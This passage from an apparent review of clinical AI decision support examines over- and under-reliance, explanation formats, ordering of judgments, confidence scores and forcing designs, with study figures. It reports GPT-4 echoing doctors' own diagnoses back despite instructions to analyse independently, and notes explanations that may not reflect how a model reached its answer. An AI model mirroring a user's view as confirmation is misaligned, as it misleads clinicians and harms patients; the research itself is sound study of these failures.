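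Two of the assumptions are unrealistic, but correcting them makes under-reliance look worse relative to over-reliance. Clinicians switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If the doctor accepts one in three corrections and one in six pieces of misleading advice, close to what Cabitza and colleagues found, under-reliance lowers accuracy by 14.2 percentage points and over-reliance by 1.9. Doctors and AIs also tend to find the same cases difficult. If both are wrong on 10% of cases, instead of the 3.75% that unrelated mistakes imply, and doctors switch at the original rate, the losses are 10.8 and 1.4 points.

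#### A check against real decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors in the same doctors. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 736 multiple-choice questions between them, then saw answers from the AI assistant CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

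| | Chances to make the error | Errors | Error rate | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance** | 171 | 61 | 35.7% | 8.3 |
| **Over-reliance** | 48 | 17 | 35.4% | 2.3 |

When the doctors disagreed with CORA, they were as likely to reject its advice when it was right as to follow it when it was wrong. But CORA was right in most of the disagreements, so under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong decisions as over-reliance. A hospital that looked only at the two error rates would wrongly conclude that the errors were equally serious.

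The prostate scans give a similar result. Based on the published figures, the radiologists lost about 13 percentage points to under-reliance and between one and two to over-reliance.

### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

So far, we have counted every mistake equally, although a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do can change our conclusion about whether the AI helps.

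Suppose that an AI is right about 60% of patients who have a disease and 85% of those who don't. The doctor is right about 75% of both groups and switches in 28% of disagreements, as before. The cost table's 60% column then describes the ill patients and its 85% column the healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, using the AI has these effects:

- The doctor detects the disease in about 71 patients instead of 75, so she misses four more.
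- She raises about 200 false alarms instead of 225, which is 25 fewer.
- Her overall accuracy rises from 75% to 77.1%.

The AI has made her more accurate, but it has done more harm than good if a missed disease is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. The more heavily we count missed diseases, the more the ill patients' column matters, and there over-reliance does nearly as much harm as under-reliance (8.4 points against 10.8). The most dangerous kind of over-reliance here is dropping a correct suspicion because the AI found nothing.

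An AI with the opposite weakness, correct for 85% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones, would lower the doctor's overall accuracy to 71.5%. She would find about three more ill patients and raise about 38 more false alarms. This would be worthwhile if missing a disease were more than about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm. To choose between these systems, a hospital needs separate figures for ill and healthy patients, and clinicians have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed disease.

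Some systems can reduce missed diagnoses without increasing false alarms. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 participants, AI support raised the share of cancers that screening detected from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared was 98.5% with and without AI. The trial compared whole screening programmes with and without AI, so its results don't show how often individual radiologists followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

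## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

A doctor working with an AI could get many more answers right if she knew which of the AI's answers to believe. Explanations are the most commonly proposed way to help her. To test an explanation, researchers can show people the same advice with and without it. The explanation helps if people accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice, or reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

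Some studies don't include both good and bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found an improvement in accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more inclined to agree would have raised their accuracy.

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, even when some of the advice is wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, they will get more answers right by following it more often, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

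### How an explanation can fail

An explanation that looks as convincing when the AI is wrong as when it is right persuades people without helping them tell good advice from bad. The table uses an invented example in which an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Both types of explanation in the table look convincing for 90% of the AI's right answers, but they differ in how often they look convincing for its wrong ones.

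| | AI right when the explanation looks convincing | AI right when it looks unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| **Convincing for 80% of wrong answers** | 82% | 67% |
| **Convincing for 20% of wrong answers** | 95% | 33% |

With the first type, the AI is right two times in three even when the explanation looks poor, so a doctor who knows nothing else about the case should follow the advice whatever the explanation looks like. With the second type, a poor explanation is a good reason to reject the advice.

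Written explanations can also draw attention away from better information. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 non-experts decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, and could open the two documents behind each verdict. They used the documents less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed.

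An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. LIME produced different overlays for three similar brain-scan networks, which showed how hard unfaithfulness is to notice from a single picture. Developers can check a saliency map by scrambling the highlighted pixels and running the model again. If the output hardly changes, those pixels can't have mattered much.

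Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a map that highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it, although the map doesn't show this. The model may instead have used a ruler or a surgeon's skin mark in the same area, which models have also learned to associate with cancer.

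### Heat maps, boxes and outlines

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether saliency maps would keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a known fault. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each used symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

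The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw saliency maps. The table gives their accuracy, calculated from the published changes.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 75.9% | 77.4% |
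| **Biased model** | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the maps recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss.

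The maps did contain clues to bias. According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its map could highlight signs of age such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and discount the prediction.

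Saliency maps also added little for specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had saliency maps, but the further gain could be due to chance. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

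#### Faster agreement

In 2024, Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI's advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US doctors, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training. Each looked at eight X-rays and then saw the AI's advice, which was right for six of them. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. The researchers call the second kind a global explanation because it describes the AI's general method of comparing patients with typical examples, although the picture changes with the diagnosis.

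| Doctors' accuracy | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **AI wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, the group shown boxes did clearly better than the group shown typical examples. When it was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes improved results or the typical examples worsened them.

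Doctors also spent less time considering advice that came with boxes, and were quicker to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. There was no sign that they caught more of the wrong advice, as they should have if the boxes had made checking more effective. Quick agreement isn't necessarily careless, though, since a box shows the doctor where to look. The doctors didn't rate the boxes as clearly more useful than the examples, so their ratings would not have revealed the effect.

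#### Naming the feature

Chanda and colleagues tried to show which parts of an image a model uses and why. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of skin lesions with the features they use for diagnosis, such as thick branching lines or grey patterns. The AI learned to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanation lists the features it based the diagnosis on and outlines them on the image.

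In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles.

| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| **Agreement with the AI** | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
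| **Agreement when the AI was wrong** | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanation raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Accuracy rose by less than a point, which could be chance. Clinicians agreed with the AI more often overall. They also seemed to agree with it more often when it was wrong, though that increase could be chance too. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may also have affected the results.

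Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, tended to gain slightly more from the explanation (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used the technique did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. This makes sense if clinicians need to check the explanation, because a list of features helps only those who can recognise them.

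A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eyes. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. On 16 images, that is roughly one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists looked at more points on the image when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreement made them work harder.

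### Written reasoning from a language model

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, so readers don't have to work out what a coloured patch means. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of those sentences matters in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The original challenge is multiple choice, but here the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI and the rest to one of three formats, all produced by GPT-4:

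- A plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- A ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- Step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, led from the findings to one diagnosis.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. They judged each diagnosis separately from its explanation, since a model can reach the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. "Followed" in the table means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first item in the ranked list.

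| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists** | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| **GPT-4's own accuracy** | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| **Gain over radiologists without AI (points)** | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Followed: right diagnosis, sound explanation** | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| **Followed: right diagnosis, faulty explanation** | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| **Followed: wrong diagnosis, sound explanation** | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
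| **Followed: wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation** | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than radiologists without AI. It also beat the plain-answer group by 7.2 points and the ranked-list group by 9.7. Compared with the plain answer, the step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. They followed right diagnoses at least as often as the plain-answer group did, and wrong ones about as often.

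#### Was it the reasoning or the better advice?

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the number of cases it got right to 16 of 20, from 15 when it gave a plain answer. That extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if every radiologist got it right after correct advice and wrong after incorrect advice.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But the advantage disappeared when the analysis included only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The percentages imply that only eight such cases remained. Radiologists were right on these 89.6% of the time with the plain answer, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the reasoning. Such high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right about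 most of the eight, so the comparison provides little evidence about wrong advice.

In the study, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty as when it was sound. This casts doubt on the researchers' view that the reasoning helped because doctors could see whether it was sound. If the radiologists had been checking the steps, faulty steps should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may instead have recognised the diagnosis as correct, which a doctor can do without accepting the argument for it.

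The evidence on wrong advice is also limited. The step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses, and the other groups saw wrong diagnoses on a different set of cases. The researchers counted how often radiologists' answers matched the advice without recording what each radiologist would have said unaided, so some of the agreement with wrong advice was probably coincidence.

#### The trouble with a ranked list

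Radiologists often matched the first diagnosis on a ranked list when it was wrong, even though the format seems to suit doctors' training in considering several diagnoses. They did so in 63% to 80% of such cases, more than twice as often as they followed wrong plain answers. The list put the wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was further down.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. That could explain the cases where the list omitted the right answer, but not why radiologists so often stopped at the first item. The order may have persuaded them. The researchers think the format could suit more accurate models, and GPT-4 is now well behind the best ones. Radiologists in all the groups rated the AI's support as about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format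 by asking them would not have discovered the problems with the list.

#### Sound reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can be accurate and still lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a model might correctly describe fluid in the lungs but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is heart failure. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong advice, and that faulty explanations harmed people's performance when the advice was right.

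The radiologists' results don't fit this pattern well. Whether they saw the plain answer or the ranked list, they followed a wrong diagnosis less often when its explanation was sound. Each figure comes from only a few cases, so the two studies may not conflict. But neither supports the hope that doctors will follow good reasons and reject bad ones.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, object to showing users this kind of reasoning at all. They argue that the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer, and that users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. They also argue that steps that read like human thought make a system seem like a mind that knows better, which encourages people to defer to it. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

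Their point about faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to know what the model relied on than when she treats the text as an argument about the patient. If the text says a mass has a bright rim, she can check the scan, regardless of how the model reached its diagnosis. The danger is that she won't check, though Lack and colleagues concede that written reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. In the radiology experiment, it didn't lead to noticeably more agreement with wrong diagnoses than a plain answer did.

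### When two assessments agree

AI systems that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results, could show what each suggests. This looks like a good way to reveal doubtful cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea outside medicine, with 240 members of the public in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars.

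Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The AI, GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, some saw both, and some saw neither. The AI was right about 75% of the cars.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
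|---|---|---|
| **Without separate verdicts** | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| **With separate verdicts** | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| **Without explanations** | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| **With explanations** | 74.6% | 62.3% |

Separate verdicts did not help people tell good advice from bad. Participants accepted both right and wrong advice more often, but only when the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, participants behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict.

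The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two verdicts agreed or not. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement probably is a good sign in many real systems, so their mistake was understandable. To help staff avoid the same mistake, a hospital should find out how often the AI is right when its verdicts agree and when they conflict, and tell staff both figures before displaying separate verdicts.

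Explanations increased acceptance of right advice. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose slightly, which could be chance, but the comparison included only about 480 pieces of wrong advice on each side, too few to rule out a rise as large as the one for right advice. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

People given both explanations and separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those given neither. Almost all of this gain came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. If people had accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the explanations and verdicts would have made them less accurate.

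### False reassurance or cheaper checking?

These results support much of Ghassemi and colleagues' 2021 argument that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual decisions. A saliency map leaves the doctor to work out why an area matters, and she is likely to find a reason that fits what she already believes. She then feels surer of the output without having learned whether it is right. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather establish that a system is reliable by testing it thoroughly on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere.

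Chanda and colleagues agree about testing but argue that doctors also need to understand the reasons for a particular diagnosis. A test shows how often a system is right, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. Their results only partly support this argument, because clinicians trusted the better explanations more but became barely more accurate.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different answer to the sceptics. They argue that people choose whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. A simplified version of their account is that checking is worthwhile when:

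*chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking*

Across five experiments, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Simpler explanations reduced over-reliance more than complicated ones did, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

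Advice about a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace the suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. Medical explanations rarely show so clearly whether the advice is right. The boxes in Prinster and colleagues' experiment seem to have helped participants consider the advice faster without making its mistakes easier to see. The participants also had little reason to check, since they were reading X-rays online for a $10 gift card and no patient depended on their answers. Doctors in a clinic have more reason to check, but they usually have less time.

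The formula also implies that explanations must become easier to check as an AI improves, or staff will stop reading them. A better AI is wrong less often, so each check is less likely to be worth the effort.

#### A noisy ECG and a faint shadow

The account helps explain why a saliency map could work well for one person and badly for another. When the Brazilian quality system flags an ECG and colours one stretch red, the technician can see at once whether that stretch is jagged with interference. If it is clean, the flag is probably wrong. The map doesn't show why the system flagged that stretch, but this hardly matters to the technician because any fault would be visible there.

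About 32% of the system's flags are wrong, so if the check takes two seconds, the technician would spend around six seconds checking for each false flag she found. Even a small benefit, such as sparing a patient an unnecessary repeat, justifies that time.

Now suppose a radiologist sees a map with red over a faint shadow in a lung. The shadow may be an early cancer or a blood vessel crossing a rib. To find out, she has to study it, compare it with the other lung and perhaps look at older scans, as she would have done without the map. If this takes three minutes and the AI is wrong one time in ten, she spends half an hour on average for each mistake she finds, assuming she never misses one. She also has to read the rest of the lungs, because the map won't show a cancer that the AI overlooked, just as the technician still has to check the recordings that the system didn't flag.

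### Which explanations pass, and for whom?

For technicians, the most promising kind of explanation is a saliency map over a visible fault, but this is a prediction based on how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. The Brazilian trial would have tested it. Saliency maps have not been shown to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, so managers shouldn't count on them as a safeguard.

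Step-by-step reasoning is the most promising format for radiologists, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a current model, many more wrong answers and the same diagnoses in every format. Until then, a plain answer is a safer default than a ranked list. For dermatologists, naming and outlining features may help those who know them well. Clinicians who rarely examine skin lesions may do better with the diagnosis alone, although they are the most likely to want an explanation.

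Clinicians tend to prefer feature attributions, and one result supports their use. In an earlier experiment cited by Mishra and colleagues, feature attributions led people to accept correct advice more often while rejecting wrong advice at least as often. The experiment still needs repeating with clinicians and patients' data. The evidence for counterfactuals is weaker. The imaging review describes a study of 118 non-experts in which counterfactuals scored higher than two other methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

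Mishra and colleagues also cite a finding that visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced people's reliance on the AI specifically when it was wrong. A reader can notice a contradiction even if she couldn't have solved the case alone, so designers who removed contradictions to make the text read better would also remove a useful warning.

Explanations are more clearly useful to people who test a system before anyone relies on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The visit was a good predictor in the training data, but the model could make serious errors in a hospital where priests visited at other times. A clinician might not be surprised to see "priest's visit" beside one dying patient's risk, but a reviewer who saw it near the top of the list of factors for thousands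 of patients would have reason to return the model for correction.

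## Which designs bring reliance into line with accuracy?

Explanations rarely show people which advice is wrong, so hospitals need other ways to help staff decide when to rely on the AI. They can change when staff see the AI's output, what comes with it and which cases the AI covers. Most of these changes target either over-trust or under-trust, and some make the other worse.

### Judging before seeing the AI

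The simplest change is to ask clinicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should protect them from automation bias, because they have to examine the patient's data and need a reason to change their answer. It may also make them too attached to their first answer, since people don't like to contradict themselves.

#### The "teammate" trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

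The AI was GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors gave the AI the case and saw its analysis before answering. The AI could also produce a table that combined the doctor's diagnoses with its own, showed who had proposed each one and criticised them all.

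| | Ordinary resources only | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed cases** | 146 | 146 | 108 |
| **Average score** | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| **Average time per case** | – | 11 min 28 s | 10 min 31 s |

Both groups did better than doctors without AI, but not clearly better than the AI alone, whose score the paper gives as 87% in one place and 90% in another. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

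The "ordinary resources" scores are for the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors in the AI-second group improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. About 96% of all participants said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence, so confidence would have been a poor way to find those 12 cases. Everett and colleagues didn't sort the doctors' decisions by whether the AI was right, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the remaining error was over-reliance and how much was under-reliance.

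The trial also found that doctors could influence the AI, although its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor who wanted a second opinion often got her own back, and could easily have mistaken it for confirmation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that this influence can help as well as harm.

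Software can prevent this without adding to the doctor's work. It should send the AI the case without the doctor's answer, save the AI's analysis, and only then compare that analysis with the doctor's answer.

#### Does judging first protect anyone?

Two earlier experiments also favoured showing the AI's answer first. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues asked 44 cardiology trainees and specialists to read 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right about 70% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses when readers saw no written explanations.

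| | Alone | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 45 | 63 | 83 |
| **Experts** | 66 | 68 | 82 |

The AI-first readers did better than the AI, so they can't simply have copied it. Even if they accepted all its correct diagnoses, they must have been right on at least 40% of the ECGs it got wrong. However, the first five ECGs always came with correct advice, which may have encouraged people to use it.

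In the other experiment, 12 radiologists read knee scans. Seeing the AI's answer first worked better than judging first only when the answer came with a saliency map. Among the less experienced radiologists who judged first, accuracy was 84% with the AI's answer alone and 73% when the map was added. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right. That would fit the prostate radiologists, who switched to the AI's answer in only a fifth of disagreements.

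In all these experiments, the AI was at least about as accurate as the unaided doctors, so an order of steps that made people accept more of its advice was likely to look good. Making a judgment before seeing the advice should help most when the AI is failing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

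Participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound didn't match the audio.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched the AI's answer. Participants who had judged first made mistakes 48% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap alone could be due to chance, but there was no sign that judging first had protected participants from the AI's errors.

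The judge-first group's confidence in their unaided answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers hadn't become less accurate. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output doesn't reliably make them more accurate, but it does create a record of what they would have decided alone. Cabitza and colleagues therefore still recommend it when a hospital introduces an AI, and at regular intervals afterwards. The record also lets the hospital check whether staff are losing skill. Mock jurors were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

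A hospital doesn't need this record for every patient. In the teammate trial, doctors who followed the AI-second instructions took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group. That would add about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases. Judging first in one case out of ten would add about three minutes.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can reduce both over-trust and under-trust if it is high for the AI's right answers and low for its wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 90% of the time and marks every output "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the scores which outputs to check.

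Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious mistakes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

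The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any design, particularly as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had found that bad advice could still mislead trained doctors. The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, but the traffic light probably helped more, since a general accuracy figure didn't protect Schlicker and colleagues' participants.

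Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so warnings had more chances to help than they would with a better AI. The average score also doesn't show whether the lights led doctors to reject any correct advice. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

#### Checking calibration by subgroup

Suppose the ECG quality system gives a confidence score with each flag. In this example with invented numbers, a hospital collects 1,000 flags marked 90% and asks doctors which of the recordings really are unreadable.

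| Patients | Flags marked 90% | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 80** | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| **80 and over** | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The scores look perfectly calibrated overall, but more than one in four flags is wrong for the older patients. A technician who trusts the 90% score will repeat too many of these patients' recordings. Until the developer corrects the scores, the screen could show the measured 72% for this group or no score at all.

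The hospital needs enough flags from each group to see this. It should repeat the check for each type of ECG machine, and for low scores as well as high ones, because a score that is too low leads staff to reject good advice.

A score can also be calibrated in the developer's tests and badly wrong in the clinic. On a test set with equal numbers of readable and unreadable ECGs, a score of "90% unreadable" means odds of 9 to 1 that the recording is unreadable. Clinics like those in Brazil have about 12.3 readable recordings for every unreadable one, so the odds for the same recording become 9 to 12.3, a probability of about 42%. The developer can correct for this only if it knows how common unreadable recordings are in each clinic.

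### Prompts that force reflection

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants, members of the public, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table combines the three forcing designs and compares them with screens that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

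| Percentage of answers | No AI | Shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64 | 48 |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance. People's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse on the rest. The published averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately. Forced reflection seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

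That trade-off may still be worthwhile where wrong advice is dangerous, such as when an AI wrongly advises that a patient with chest pain can wait. It makes less sense for a flagged ECG, because repeating a good recording does little harm.

People also tended to rate the most protective designs as the least pleasant to use, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. Professionals doing high-stakes work may accept the inconvenience more readily, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, describe the results of interventions against over-reliance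 as mixed.

A 30-second wait would also take up between a tenth and a sixth of the three to five minutes a triage nurse has for each patient. If she faced it with every patient, she would soon learn to do something else while she waited. It would be better to interrupt her only when her urgency rating differs from the AI's, or when she is about to lower a patient's urgency.

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts, and people can check a full explanation quickly in both.

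Making the AI's output easier to check may therefore work better than making it harder to accept. Warren and colleagues put the source documents one click away in the same window, and people rated those documents the most useful information on the screen, whether or not the AI was right. In an earlier study they cite, where the sources were links to outside pages, people opened one or more only 22% to 28% of the time. For an ECG, the equivalent is to show the full-size trace beside the flag.

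### Training on known failures

Staff need to know when a system tends to be wrong to decide whether to follow it or their own judgment on a particular case. They can learn this from training on the system's known failures, but not from general training that only teaches them AI can be wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 ECGs, a doctor who followed the AI on ordinary traces but not on those from patients with pacemakers got 930 right, compared with 880 for the AI alone. She could learn this rule in a short session by reading traces and, after each one, seeing the AI's answer and then the correct answer.

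The session has to include the AI's successes too. If it showed only failures, she might start overruling the AI on half the ordinary traces as well. She would then get 890 right, and under-reliance would cancel most of the benefit of the training.

The evidence for this kind of training is mostly indirect. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 examples of the AI's output and still combined it badly with their own readings, which suggests that examples are not enough unless they reveal a pattern. Some failures have no pattern that people can recognise, and a software update can make what people have learned out of date.

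A training mode might also hide the AI's recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people learned more about a subject when they saw an explanation without a recommendation than when they used standard explainable AI. For example, a new technician could see a coloured area on a trace and decide whether the recording was good enough to send.

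### Feedback on outcomes

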